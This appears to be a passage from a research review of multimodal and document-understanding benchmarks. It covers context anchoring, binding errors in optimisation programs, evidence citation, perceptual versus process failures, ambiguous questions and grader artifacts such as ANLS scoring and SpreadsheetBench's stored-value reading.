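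In MMCL-Bench, Chen and colleagues distinguish more clearly between kinds of failure. They label a failure "visual evidence extraction" if the model reaches the correct source but misreads it, and "context anchoring" if the model never finds the correct page, frame, region or example. Two other labels cover wrong reasoning from the right evidence and badly constructed answers. A failure can have up to three labels.

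The benchmark has 102 tasks, each requiring the model to learn a rule, procedure or pattern from teaching material and apply it to a new case. In one task, for example, it has to work out the next assembly step from a manual and a partly built model. Chen and colleagues tested six model settings and counted a task as solved only if the response met every criterion. GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored highest, at 26.5 percent.

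Context anchoring accounted for 14 to 32 percent of failures in tasks that follow a procedure, depending on the model. The range was 0 to 6 percent in tasks with an explicit rule system and 0 to 13 percent in tasks where the model had to infer a pattern from examples. Weighting these shares by the number of failures gives the 5 to 11 percent mentioned earlier. By the same calculation, misreadings of the right source made up about 33 to 45 percent of failures, so models in this benchmark misread the right source several times as often as they looked in the wrong place.

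The boundary between visual evidence extraction and context anchoring is least reliable for row and column errors. The labelling instructions list a misread "row/column" under the first and a failure to find the relevant row or column under the second, so a wrong-row error could go under either. An AI agent assigned the labels from the response, the criteria and the judge's verdict. It did not see the images, so it would often have had to guess whether the model had looked at the wrong row or misread the right one. The researchers checked only some of its work.

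Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the model where to look. On a set of assembly-manual tasks, giving GPT-5.4 the relevant page number raised the share of criteria it met from 59.0 to 70.5 percent, but it still solved none of the tasks completely. Given a cropped view of the relevant content instead, it solved 12.5 percent of the tasks but met only 63.8 percent of the criteria. Most of these tasks require the model to get several more steps right after finding the page.

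Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) show in *GDP.xlsx* that newer models still leave out evidence that is in the file. Their benchmark has 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each about a complete workbook or data file. The agent can open the file and run code on it for up to an hour. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion the professional set. Of 20 model configurations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate at 38.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3 percent. The median was 19.3 percent.

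Garre and colleagues examine four failed attempts, and in all of them the answer left out something the file contained:

- Muse Spark 1.3 had to list tenancies with either a discount ending or a break clause that the tenant could use. It found six of the nine and missed the three that qualified only through a break clause, which were on another tab.
- GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight codes that record whether a patient is housebound. All eight were in the same data dictionary.
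- Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong electrical cabinet. The label of the right one appears only in a diagram pasted onto a worksheet.
- GPT-6 Astra recommended two products as ready when only one was cleared, and stated that the workbook did not identify who handled a pending certification. Another tab did.

Three of these failures are mainly failures at the last of the six steps, checking whether anything else qualifies. For the cabinet, the model chose a plausible candidate from a list and never pointed to the sheet with the diagram. Garre and colleagues suggest that an explicit search step, such as listing every tab and embedded object before answering, would target errors like these. They did not test this, and their agent received no spreadsheet-specific instructions, so the benchmark results don't show whether a written rule would fix these errors.

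Four attempts are also too few to give a rate. The overall scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of office requests, because the professionals built their tasks around work on which AI models had already failed them. But many of the tasks require binding. In 24 of the 70, the agent has to choose between competing sources, such as a projection and a confirmed figure, and in 41 it has to connect information across worksheets.

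### What happens when the model gets the right data

Gao and colleagues come closest to measuring binding on its own. They give a model a business problem in words and ask it to write a program that finds the best plan. For example, a factory has 69.83 reactor hours to share among several products, including a catalyst. It can make up to six batches of the catalyst, each of which earns 7.12 and takes 1.85 reactor hours. The researchers split the job into modeling, which means choosing the right variables, constraints and objective, and binding, which means putting every number in its proper place.

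They tested nine models on 248 problems of this kind and classified each failure by looking at the program. If the program had the right number of variables and constraints but gave the wrong result, they called the failure a binding error. Binding errors made up 64 percent of failures for Claude Opus 4.6, 83 percent for GPT-5 and 92 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

In one of GPT-5's failures, the program had 12 variables and 13 constraints and was correct except for one number. GPT-5 had also used a coefficient of 3.16 from the constraint on safety risk in the constraint on late deliveries, which is the numerical equivalent of reading from the neighbouring row. The error changed the result from 581.41 to 580.06, a difference that a person would be unlikely to notice.

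The classification probably overstates binding errors somewhat, because a program can have the right number of variables and constraints and still contain a modeling error, such as treating whole batches as divisible or turning "at most" into "at least". A better test is to hold the structure fixed and add more data. On transportation problems with the same formulation at both sizes, GPT-5-nano solved all 50 small instances but only 32 percent of the large ones, while GPT-5 fell from 100 to 90 percent.

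A model that rarely misplaces a number can still be likely to misplace at least one when a problem has many. If it places each of k numbers correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it places all of them correctly with probability p^k. At 99 percent accuracy per number, it places every number correctly about 90 percent of the time in a problem with 10 numbers, and about 37 percent of the time in one with 100.

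Gao and colleagues then changed how GPT-5-nano received the data on 100 problems, half about staffing and half about transportation under uncertain demand. In the first condition, it worked from the full prompt as usual. In the second, it received a file with the correctly extracted data, so its program could load the numbers without copying them. In the third, it extracted the data into a file itself, then wrote the program in a separate stage.

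| How GPT-5-nano got the data | Staffing, solved of 50 | Transportation, solved of 50 | Total of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the prompt, in one stage | 29 | 18 | 47 |
| From a correct file | 47 | 31 | 78 |
| From a file it extracted itself | 20 | 11 | 31 |

With the correct file, the model solved 31 more problems, so errors in getting the data into the program accounted for more than half of the original failures. In a related test on 150 problems, the file raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 83.3 to 100 percent and GPT-5-nano's from 38.0 to 65.3 percent. GPT-5-nano's accuracy was still 64.0 percent when the researchers padded the prompt back to its original length with irrelevant text, so the gain does not come from a shorter prompt. But a correct file also specifies each number's meaning and units, so some of the gain may come from removing ambiguity.

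The 31 in the last row is evidence that an added step of care doesn't always help, even one that a sensible person might put in a skill file. When the model wrote down the data before using it, it solved 6 problems that it had failed when working in one stage, but failed 22 that it had solved.

The extraction stage was itself a binding task, and doing it separately did not make GPT-5-nano better at binding. In 15 of the 100 cases, it did not produce a file that a program could read. In others, it recorded "90% confidence" as 90 when the program needed 0.9, left out whole fields, or wrote an empty value instead of a zero. It also invented field names. Some of these are format errors, which a single-stage attempt has fewer chances to make because there is no file to pass on.

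The model solves 78 percent of problems when the file is right. If it can never recover from a bad file, the extraction has to be good enough at least about 60 percent of the time (0.47 / 0.78) for two stages to match the 47 percent solved in one. The two-stage result was 31 percent, which implies that the extraction was good enough about 40 percent of the time (0.31 / 0.78).

A separate extraction stage can still work if the extraction model is reliable. Gao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model only to extract data and paired it with a model they had not trained, which wrote the programs. Together they solved 58.1 percent of the factory-type problems, compared with 51.2 percent for a model of the same size trained to do the whole job.

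Rewording the prompt barely changed accuracy. On the 248 problems, GPT-5-nano scored 49.2 percent with the basic prompt, 45.7 with explicit warnings about mistakes, and 50.0 with either extra reasoning or a second pass. These differences could be due to chance. The test covered only one small model and one type of problem, but it suggests that telling a model to be careful with numbers is a poor substitute for having a program load them.

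### Right answers from the wrong place, and the reverse

A model can also give the right answer and point to the wrong evidence. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test for this by requiring the model to answer and to draw a box around the evidence. They usually compare the model's box with a reference box by intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Many count a box as correct if this ratio reaches 0.5.

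Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which average about 41 pages each. A model earns credit only if its answer is right and its citation either overlaps the key evidence or, in the view of an AI judge, supports the answer. The answer scores of three leading models were nearly identical, but their joint scores were far apart:

| Model | Answer score | Answer and citation both right |
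| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

Ma and colleagues report that citing the wrong page or the wrong element of a page accounts for 35 to 52 percent of all failures, depending on the model. Applied to the pass rates above, that range implies that about 10 to 14 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers cited the wrong place, and about 20 to 26 percent of GPT-5.4's. Subtracting the joint score from the answer score would not give these shares, because the answer score is an average rating and the joint score is a pass rate.

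Boxes that were merely imprecise made up only 1 to 5 percent of failures, but this doesn't quite rule out errors in drawing the boxes. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly but cited regions that were blank or incomplete. Since the answer can't have come from a blank region, the model may have used the right evidence but reported the wrong coordinates, perhaps because different model families learn different coordinate scales.

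A benchmark has to report answers and locations separately as well as together to estimate the reverse error, where the location is right and the answer is wrong. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) do this in *DocAttriBench*, which draws on DocVQA and other document tests. They adapted the prompts and the way they read coordinates to each model. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-32B, the strongest general model they tested, and MAPPET-8B, a smaller model they trained to locate evidence. The last two columns are the answer score and the location score, each minus the joint score. They are approximate because the location score is an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and surplus boxes.

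| Model | Test | Answer right | Location right | Both right | Right answer, wrong location | Right location, wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | DocVQA | 72.9 | 41.8 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | SlideVQA | 73.2 | 30.6 | 22.4 | 50.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | LongDocURL | 51.6 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 22.5 |
| MAPPET-8B | DocVQA | 61.9 | 75.3 | 44.1 | 17.8 | 31.2 |
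| MAPPET-8B | SlideVQA | 66.1 | 73.3 | 44.4 | 21.7 | 28.9 |
| MAPPET-8B | LongDocURL | 50.3 | 69.4 | 31.8 | 18.5 | 37.6 |

On DocVQA, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the right answer with the wrong location on about 44 percent of questions, and the right location with the wrong answer on about 12 percent. For MAPPET-8B, which was trained to find the evidence, the figures were about 18 and 31 percent. The training made it much better at finding the evidence, but it still often gave a wrong answer after finding it.

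Scoring only the answer hides both problems. It gives full marks to a right answer even if the model guessed it, remembered it from training or found it in a passage about something else. It also gives the same zero to a model that opened the wrong page and to one that found the right table but read the column next to the correct one. Qwen3-VL-32B has a higher answer score than MAPPET-8B on all three tests, but someone who has to check each answer against the page might well prefer MAPPET-8B.

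The reference box in DocAttriBench surrounds a whole paragraph, picture or table, so a model can box the correct region and still read the wrong cell. In the depot example, a model that boxed the table and answered with Southport's profit would have the right location but the wrong answer. Some of the errors in the last column are probably of this kind, but we can't tell how many from the scores.

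*ViTaB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can cite the individual table cells that support an answer. Its rows and columns are labeled, so a model can cite a cell as B3 or E7. On average, four small open models answered 49 to 55 percent of questions correctly, depending on the table's format. In a separate task, the researchers gave the models the correct answer and asked which cells supported it. The models cited the right cells 34 percent of the time for tables shown as images, 26 percent for tables in Markdown (a plain-text format) and 1 percent for tables in JSON (a nested data format).

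The models found rows more reliably than columns. They got the row right 72 percent of the time and the column 30 percent in Markdown tables, compared with 61 and 44 percent in images. This makes sense for tables with stacked headers, where a row often has one obvious name but several columns can share a year or category. *TraceBack* (2026) also reports that citing exact cells is harder than citing rows or columns. Its method of splitting a question into smaller ones helped most at the cell level, while ordinary step-by-step prompting generally did poorly.

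All of these citation scores measure whether a model can say where the evidence is, which may not be where it got its answer. *DRAGON* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave models a diagram, a question and the correct answer, and asked only for boxes around the evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at most 9.3 percent on charts. A model that does this badly even when given the answer will often draw the wrong box after reading the right bar. Similarly, in *ExStrucTiny* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, the best page accuracy was 84.3 percent, while the best average box overlap was 14.4 percent. So the 44 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B on DocVQA is better read as an upper limit on how often it took a right answer from the wrong place.

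The DRAGON results are another example of an added step with mixed effects. When Iyengar and colleagues asked models to list the relevant elements before locating them, Claude's score on charts fell from 9.0 to 2.4 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 6.5 to 9.2 percent.

Some studies outside document tasks avoid the problem with boxes. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) controls when parts of an image reach the model and reports that 39 percent of correct answers came before the evidence needed for them. Those answers can't have been based on that evidence, however well the model draws boxes. *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026) checks whether the region a model marks on a satellite image fits its answer. For about 15 percent of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a wrong answer and marked a region that agreed with it. If a model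 miscounts the buildings and marks the same wrong number of them, a reader who checks only that the two agree will accept the mistake.

In *SciEGQA* (2025), which covers scientific documents, one model marks the evidence and a second model, the same in every run, must answer from the marked region alone. Across 14 locating models, the quality of the location and the accuracy of the answer were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.98). With this design, a wrong location usually leads to a wrong answer, so even a score based only on answers would reflect the error.

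## Do models miss the evidence, or see it and not use it?

A model that answers from the wrong column may have misread the table, or read it correctly and then used the wrong column.

Researchers who sort failures by cause disagree about whether models more often miss the evidence or see it and fail to use it. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, 66 percent of failures on images were perceptual, such as misreading which way an object faces. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (2026) attributes 46 percent of Grok-4.1-Fast's failures to observation. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) instead describes basic perception as often adequate and attributes the main weakness to how models interpret the task and tie evidence to the answer. In one of its cases, a chart plots rates for several age groups, and the question asks for the "difference in the age". The model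 read the labels correctly but compared the ages instead of the rates.

These tests use different tasks, and sorting errors by cause involves guesswork. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Claude Opus 5 assigned a cause to each error based on the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but these often fit more than one cause. It is more informative to change one thing at a time, such as the evidence or the instructions, and see which change removes the error.

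### Telling the two failures apart

Dai and colleagues built a benchmark, VPAC-Bench, around this approach. It separates perceptual failures, where the model never extracted the evidence it needed, from process failures, where the model extracted the evidence but still answered wrongly.

Suppose a model is asked "What color is the car?" about a photograph of three cars. If it notices only one car and gives its colour, that is a perceptual failure. Listing all three and still giving one colour is a process failure, because Dai and colleagues' procedure calls for describing all the cars or asking which one is meant.

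Nobody can directly observe what evidence a model has extracted, so it has to be inferred from indirect signs. The most obvious sign is the model's written reasoning, but this can mislead. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tested models that write remarks such as "let me check the figure again". After a model had reasoned about an image, the experiment swapped the image for a similar-looking one with a different meaning. The models mostly missed the swap, and accuracy fell by up to 60 percent. A model's statement that it is checking an image is therefore weak evidence that it did.

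Researchers can also check a model's internal activations for signs that it registered the evidence. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The classifiers separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with 77.2 percent accuracy on one dataset and 93.8 percent on another. On the first dataset, the model almost never asked for clarification by default. So the model had some information about the ambiguity before it answered, although the classifiers may have relied partly on how the questions were worded.

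*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined attention, which is roughly how much weight a model gives each part of its input. In the later layers, attention concentrated on the image region containing the evidence even when the model answered incorrectly. This makes it less likely that the models overlooked the region, but a model can attend to a digit and still misread it.

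### Several cars and one answer

Dai and colleagues' first experiment used photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. In 457 cases, several objects fitted the question, and in 330 only one did. They tested five models under four conditions:

- Default: the model gets the image and the question.
- Listing: the model has to list the visible candidates before it answers.
- Marks: the image comes with the objects marked, but the prompt gives no procedure.
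- Procedure: the image has the same marks, and the prompt tells the model to inspect the candidates, judge whether the question picks out one of them, and then decide how to respond.

The table gives the percentage of ambiguous questions on which the model described several candidates or asked which one was meant. The researchers repeated the test with 100 ambiguous questions from GQA, another collection of questions about images.

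| Model | Images | Default | Listing | Marks | Procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | COCO | 0.0 | 45.1 | 0.7 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GQA | 0.0 | 35.0 | 3.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | COCO | 3.5 | 44.7 | 9.8 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GQA | 5.0 | 52.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | COCO | 0.0 | 37.0 | 5.0 | 87.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | GQA | 0.0 | 42.0 | 31.0 | 92.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | COCO | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
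| Mistral-Small-3.2 | GQA | 3.0 | 29.0 | 2.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | COCO | 3.0 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GQA | 20.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 | 61.0 |

By default, the models gave a single answer to 95.8 to 100 percent of the ambiguous COCO questions. The last two columns are the most useful to compare, because the model gets the same marked image in both. For GPT-5.4-mini on COCO, adding the procedure raised correct handling from 0.7 to 88.8 percent, so an inability to find the objects can't explain most of its failures. With the procedure, every model still answered at least 99 percent of the unambiguous questions directly, so GPT-5.4-mini wasn't simply hedging on every question.

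Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, did as well on COCO with listing alone as with the full procedure, and it did better with listing alone on GQA, 71 percent to 61. With 100 questions, that ten-point difference could be chance, but there is no sign that Gemini needed the extra steps. Marks also helped GLM-4.6V on GQA, though not on COCO. The COCO results for Gemini, GLM and Mistral come from only 100 ambiguous questions each.

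Dai and colleagues don't report how often the models' lists were correct, which matters for their diagnosis. Mistral committed to one answer on 85 percent of the COCO questions even in the listing condition. If many of its lists contained only one car, those are perceptual failures by the paper's definition. They write in the abstract that models which correctly list the candidates still commit to one answer more than 95 percent of the time, but that figure matches the results from the default condition, in which nobody asked for a list. The range in the listing condition was 10 to 85 percent.

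The procedure explains how to inspect the evidence, but its last step also tells the models that they can answer, list the possibilities or ask. That instruction could change the responses of a model that would otherwise always give one answer. The experiment has no condition that states these options without the inspection steps, as a format-only control would.

Riedler and colleagues ran a similar control on other models. They told each model to ask for clarification if it was unclear which object the question meant, but gave it no steps for inspecting the image. Qwen3-VL-8B then asked for clarification on 44 percent of ambiguous questions. When the researchers also adjusted its activations to encourage asking, the rate rose to 92 percent. Across the three models tested, however, this combination also led to needless questions when the meaning was clear. Stating the options therefore probably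 accounts for a good part of the effect that Dai and colleagues attribute to procedure, though the two studies used different models and questions.

### Matching the procedure to the picture

Dai and colleagues next wrote a general procedure: extract the relevant objects and their state, check which relations matter, and commit only to what the evidence supports. They tested it by asking models to judge whether 100 captions about spatial relations, such as one object being under another, were true or false. With the procedure, Gemini's accuracy rose from 44 to 87 percent, GPT-5.4-mini's from 66 to 77, and Qwen's from 76 to 80, while Mistral's fell from 73 to 70. GLM has no result for this condition.

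Only Gemini's change is too large to attribute to chance, but it isn't good evidence for the procedure. Gemini scored 86 percent when the prompt asked only for the visible evidence, so the rest of the procedure added just one percentage point. Its default score of 44 percent is also below what random guessing would give on an evenly balanced set of captions, so how Gemini replied by default, and not just what it saw, may have lowered that score.

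The last stage used photographs of activities such as assembling furniture or crossing a road. The model had to say how far the activity had progressed, for example setting up, under way or finished. Reviewers had labelled each photograph with the boundary it fell near, such as the point when a tool first touches the object or when the intended change is complete.

Across the four main groups of activities, models scored 40.8 percent with the general procedure, 40.3 by default, and 46.6 with the best of five ordinary step-by-step prompts. With a procedure written for the image's own boundary, they scored 73.4 percent. In a smaller test of three models on physical changes, they scored 26.7 percent with a procedure for the wrong boundary and 46.1 with the general one, so detailed instructions evidently need to match the boundary in the image.

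However, the matched procedure relied on the reviewers' labels, which reveal part of the answer by narrowing the choice to two stages. To measure this effect, Dai and colleagues gave the models only the boundary and the two possible stages. The next table compares the results. Answers that the grading program could not read count as wrong.

| Activity | Default | Two stages named | Matched procedure |
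| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical changes | 26.3 | 55.7 | 76.7 |
| Assembly | 46.2 | 55.8 | 78.8 |
| Traffic | 47.1 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| Object use | 37.1 | 33.3 | 57.5 |

The matched procedure beats the two-stage prompt by 21 to 28 points, but some of this advantage comes from answer formatting. Only the procedure specified an output format, and the grading program could read 78 to 89 percent of its answers, compared with 66 to 73 percent for the two-stage prompt. Counting only readable answers, the procedure's advantage ranged from 16.7 points for Mistral to minus 1.4 for GLM. It also reversed for drawing and craft, where the two-stage prompt scored 79.2 percent and the procedure 42.9 percent.

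The models were poor at choosing their own procedure. Three had to identify the boundary first and were right between 35.0 and 61.7 percent of the time, depending on the model and activity. Using the procedure they had chosen, they averaged 47.8 percent on physical changes and 42.8 on assembly, compared with 86.1 and 85.0 when the procedure was based on the reviewers' labels. They scored 51.1 and 45.6 with a prompt that asked only for visible evidence, slightly higher than with the self-chosen procedures. Picking the right procedure requires knowing roughly what the photograph shows, which is much of what the question was testing.

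### A checklist that changed nothing

In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked models to say where a street photograph was taken. They gave the models a true but imprecise hint of the form "I took this photo near X", where X was between 0.5 and 6 kilometres away. Models often just repeated the hint. Zhang and Wang tested whether models would rely on the picture more if they had to write down what was in it, but found no measurable benefit.

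The researchers added a checklist covering infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, the script on signs, and terrain. The model had to describe each item or write "not visible", then base its answer on the list. They tested three models and compared 2,538 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, with the same photograph and hint. An answer counted as a hit if it was within a kilometre of the true location and more specific than the city.

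Zhang and Wang set their success criteria before the run, and the checklist failed all of them. They called a site legible if models found the location at least half the time without a hint, and illegible otherwise. The hit rate did not change at illegible sites and rose by 1.04 points at legible ones, a rise that could easily be chance. The typical answer at an illegible site was still about as far from the true location as the hint was, except when the hint was more than three kilometres off.

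The models had followed the instruction. At least 99.7 percent of each model's responses contained the checklist, and only 7 percent of the entries were marked "not visible". Zhang and Wang conclude that a checklist can only reorganize evidence the model has already extracted, and that the models had extracted none at the illegible sites.

This explanation seems roughly right for the illegible sites, but "illegible" describes the models' scores, not the images. The models always commented on the architecture, and they may have seen the buildings well enough but not known which neighbourhood has buildings like that. The explanation also doesn't cover the legible sites, where the models had usable evidence and the checklist still made no clear difference.

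Another prompt warned that the user's hint might be inaccurate and told the model to rely mainly on the image. Across all five models in the study, this raised the hit rate by 3.94 points at legible sites and by a negligible 0.46 at illegible ones. So at the legible sites, models had been giving the hint too much weight when they had better evidence in the image. An instruction about weighing evidence reduced this process failure, but one about describing evidence did not.

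Zhang and Wang's prompt also forbade the answer "unknown", so their models couldn't decline to pick one answer, which is where all of the improvement in the car experiment came from. The two studies are compatible because a procedure can stop a model from claiming more than its evidence supports, but it can't supply a location that the model doesn't know.

### What each pattern of results diagnoses

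Similar interventions can lead researchers to opposite conclusions. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models describe each picture in words before solving visual puzzles. GPT-4o's score on Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles, rose from 8.05 to 20.13 percent, and the researchers took this as evidence that perception was the bottleneck. But writing a description also gives the model more text to work through before it answers, so the gain alone doesn't show that perception was the problem.

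Their second experiment is more convincing. On puzzles about which objects activate a device, the older model LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.5 percent when it reasoned from its own descriptions of the pictures and 82.5 percent when it reasoned from GPT-4o's. Only the descriptions changed, so LLaVA-1.5 must have been missing a lot in the pictures. Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they gave GPT-5-nano the correct data file.

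Another option is to test one step on its own. In *FORGE* (2026), a benchmark of manufacturing tasks, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 98.9 percent at matching labelled parts to their positions in a single image. If a model finds the parts this well but fails the full task, the fault probably lies in a later step, though the cause could be a lack of manufacturing knowledge rather than a skipped check.

Marking the evidence had little effect on most models in the car experiment, whereas Liu and colleagues consistently improved accuracy by highlighting the region their models attended to most. The difference in questions probably explains this. Highlighting shows a model where to look when one region holds the answer, but when there are three cars, marking all three doors doesn't show it how to handle more than one car.

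| Result | Likely fault | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another model's description raises the score | The model missed or misread the evidence | The description does some of the reasoning |
| Listing the evidence is enough | The model can extract the evidence but doesn't use it by default | Writing more before answering helps |
| A procedure helps and marks on the same objects don't | The model has the evidence and skips a step | The procedure reveals which kind of reply scores well |
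| Only a procedure matched to the case helps | The model can't tell which check applies | The match gives away part of the answer |
| The model completes a checklist and the score stays the same | The model lacks the evidence or the knowledge to interpret it | The checklist targets the wrong step |

### Is it a mistake to give one answer?

The car experiment shows a process failure only if the model was wrong to pick one car. There is some evidence that people wouldn't pick just one. Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024), in *RAcQUEt*, asked four people questions such as "What color is the bus?" about images with several buses. In 91 of 100 replies, they described more than one object or asked which was meant. But they had been told that some questions might be hard to understand without context and that the conversation could continue. Without that hint, they might have named a single colour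 more often.

When the 2024 models in that study described a single object, they chose the largest or most central one about 77 percent of the time, compared with 45 to 52 percent for a random choice. On 45 generated images of two people who were about equally large and central, GPT-4o described both in all but one case. It seems to have treated the most prominent object as the one being asked about. People do this too, and someone who photographs a car with others parked behind it usually wants to know about the one in front.

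Reasoning step by step did not make the models more likely to disclose the choice in their final answers. GPT-4o mentioned several candidates in its reasoning in 69 percent of responses, but rarely in its final answers. This fits the process-failure account, though a model that considers three buses and answers about the nearest may also be making a sensible guess about which one the question means.

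In *AQuA*, Jang and Kim (2026) set a rule that a model should answer directly if one object clearly stands out, list the answers if there are two or three candidates, and ask for clarification if there are many. They then had people choose among these three options for 200 questions. The majority choice matched the rule on 98 of the 100 questions meant to be answered directly, but on only 64 of the 100 meant for listing or asking. Some people disagreed about whether to list or ask, and others thought one object stood out enough to answer directly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often picked one object even in scenes with many candidates.

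Some of the single answers that Dai and colleagues count as failures may reflect reasonable readings of the question. The wording of the answer also matters. Testoni and colleagues put "The bus in the middle is blue" in a separate category from "The bus is red" because the first reply lets the person notice and correct a misunderstanding. Dai and colleagues' scores don't make this distinction. It would matter on a page with two invoices, where "The total is $410" gives the reader no reason to suspect a second total.

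## How much of the gap is an unstated rule of the grader?

Models lose some marks for breaking rules that nobody told them about, and the share of marks lost this way varies widely between tests. On a set of database queries, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0 percent when given no skill and 64.7 percent once the prompt stated the required output form, although about two-thirds of its queries were right both times. On API-Bank, a test of calls to software services, stating the form barely changed the same model's score, while general advice on procedure raised it by 19 points.

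Both results come from Chen and colleagues' study of function calling. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues ran such a comparison, so the best evidence for their benchmarks is how the graders work and which learned rules would matter outside the benchmark.

### How a correct answer loses marks

Exact-match scoring is all or nothing, while DocVQA's own measure, ANLS, gives partial credit based on edit distance. Let d(a, g) be the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's answer a into the stored answer g, and let |a| and |g| be their lengths. Then

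NL(a, g) = d(a, g) / max(|a|, |g|)

and the score is 1 − NL(a, g) if NL(a, g) is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the benchmark accepts several answers to a question, the closest one counts.

The table shows how both measures score some short answers, assuming the answers are not cleaned up before the exact match. The spacing of "R.W. Engel" and the choice between "7" and "Table 7" come from SkillBoost's rules for DocVQA, and the other cases are invented.

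| Stored answer | Model's answer | Fault | Exact match | ANLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R.W. Engel | R. W. Engel | Extra space | 0 | 0.91 |
| $15,000.00 | 15,000.00 | Missing symbol | 0 | 0.90 |
| $15,000.00 | $75,000.00 | Wrong amount | 0 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 12. | Extra full stop | 0 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 7. | Extra full stop | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Table 7 | Extra word | 0 | 0 |
| Table 7 | Table 8 | Wrong table | 0 | 0.86 |

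Adding k characters to a correct answer of n characters gives an ANLS score of n / (n + k), or 0 if k is at least n. A stray space in a long name therefore lowers the score only slightly, but a full stop after a one-digit answer reduces it to 0.

Under SkillBoost's skill file, the model should answer "7", not "Table 7", when a question asks for the table number, but should keep needed prefixes such as "Schedule" or "series". Even a perfectly careful reader could not tell from the page which prefixes are needed, because that depends on what the annotators typed.

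Following rules like these raises a score more when grading is all-or-nothing. Suppose one answer in ten is a correct ten-character string plus a stray space, and the rest are perfect. Removing the space raises the exact-match score from 90 to 100, but it raises the average ANLS only from 99.1 to 100. Lin and colleagues mention ANLS in the skill file, but they count each case as right or wrong when deciding whether to accept an edit. Yang and colleagues say they use each benchmark's native evaluator, but also that they report hard success or exact match, so it's unclear which scale their DocVQA scores are on.

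Some of the lost marks do look like carelessness rather than missing information. Version 2 of SkillBoost's DocVQA file already gave the model the rules on spacing, currency signs and how much text to copy, but the model did not apply them reliably. Version 3 turns them into a checklist to go through just before answering. Lin and colleagues don't report how much the checklist helped.

### Formulas that the grader reads as blank

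*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 912 questions from Excel forums. Each question comes with several workbooks containing different values, so a solution that fits only one set of numbers fails.

A correct formula can score zero on this benchmark because the grader reads only stored values. An Excel file can hold both a formula and its last calculated value, but the openpyxl library writes only the formula. The grader therefore reads a blank cell where a person using Excel would see the right number.

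The model may get no sign of the problem. In Lin and colleagues' runs, the exchange ends as soon as the code runs without an error, and writing a formula causes no error. Without a skill, the models took an average of 1.1 rounds, so they rarely had a second round to review their work.

Both papers' skill files solve this by having the model compute the result in Python and write the plain number. Yang and colleagues say their rule applies "even if the prompt mentions formulas such as INDEX/MATCH or XLOOKUP". A plain number is the wrong answer for a user who asked for a lookup formula, because it won't update when the user edits a price. The benchmark's varied workbooks don't catch this, because they test whether the model's code handles different data, not whether the finished workbook stays correct after an edit.

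The rule is sometimes reasonable, because some users only want a number, and a formula without a stored value also causes trouble outside the benchmark, for example when another program imports the file without calculating it. But a careful analyst could write the formula, have a spreadsheet program calculate it, and save the file, which would give the user a working formula and the grader the right value. When the user asked for a formula, following the learned rule earns the mark without giving them one.

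Whether the original mistake was careless depends on whether the instructions warned that the grader reads stored values. The default prompts in the SkillOpt and SkillBoost runs may have included this warning, but neither paper prints them. Without it, the formula was a reasonable choice. Ma and colleagues say they want to immerse models in the actual workflow of spreadsheet users, and that aim gives no reason to prefer fixed numbers to formulas.

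Other rules in the SpreadsheetBench skill file would help any user. Yang and colleagues list inspecting the real workbook instead of a preview, finding headers across several sheets, filling the whole target range, and reopening the saved file to check for blanks. In the run they describe, all the accepted edits together raised the score from 40.4 to 78.9. An easy way to find out how much of that gain came from blank formulas would be to open every workbook from the no-skill run in a spreadsheet program, save it, and grade it again. If the score rose from 40 to 70, most of the gap would be an artifact of how the grader reads files.

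### The strongest statement or the exact fit

The two papers' rules for LiveMathematicianBench are meant to prevent opposite mistakes. An invented question shows the difference: "A number n is divisible by 4 and by 6. Which statement is correct?"

- A: n is even.
- B: n is divisible by 12.
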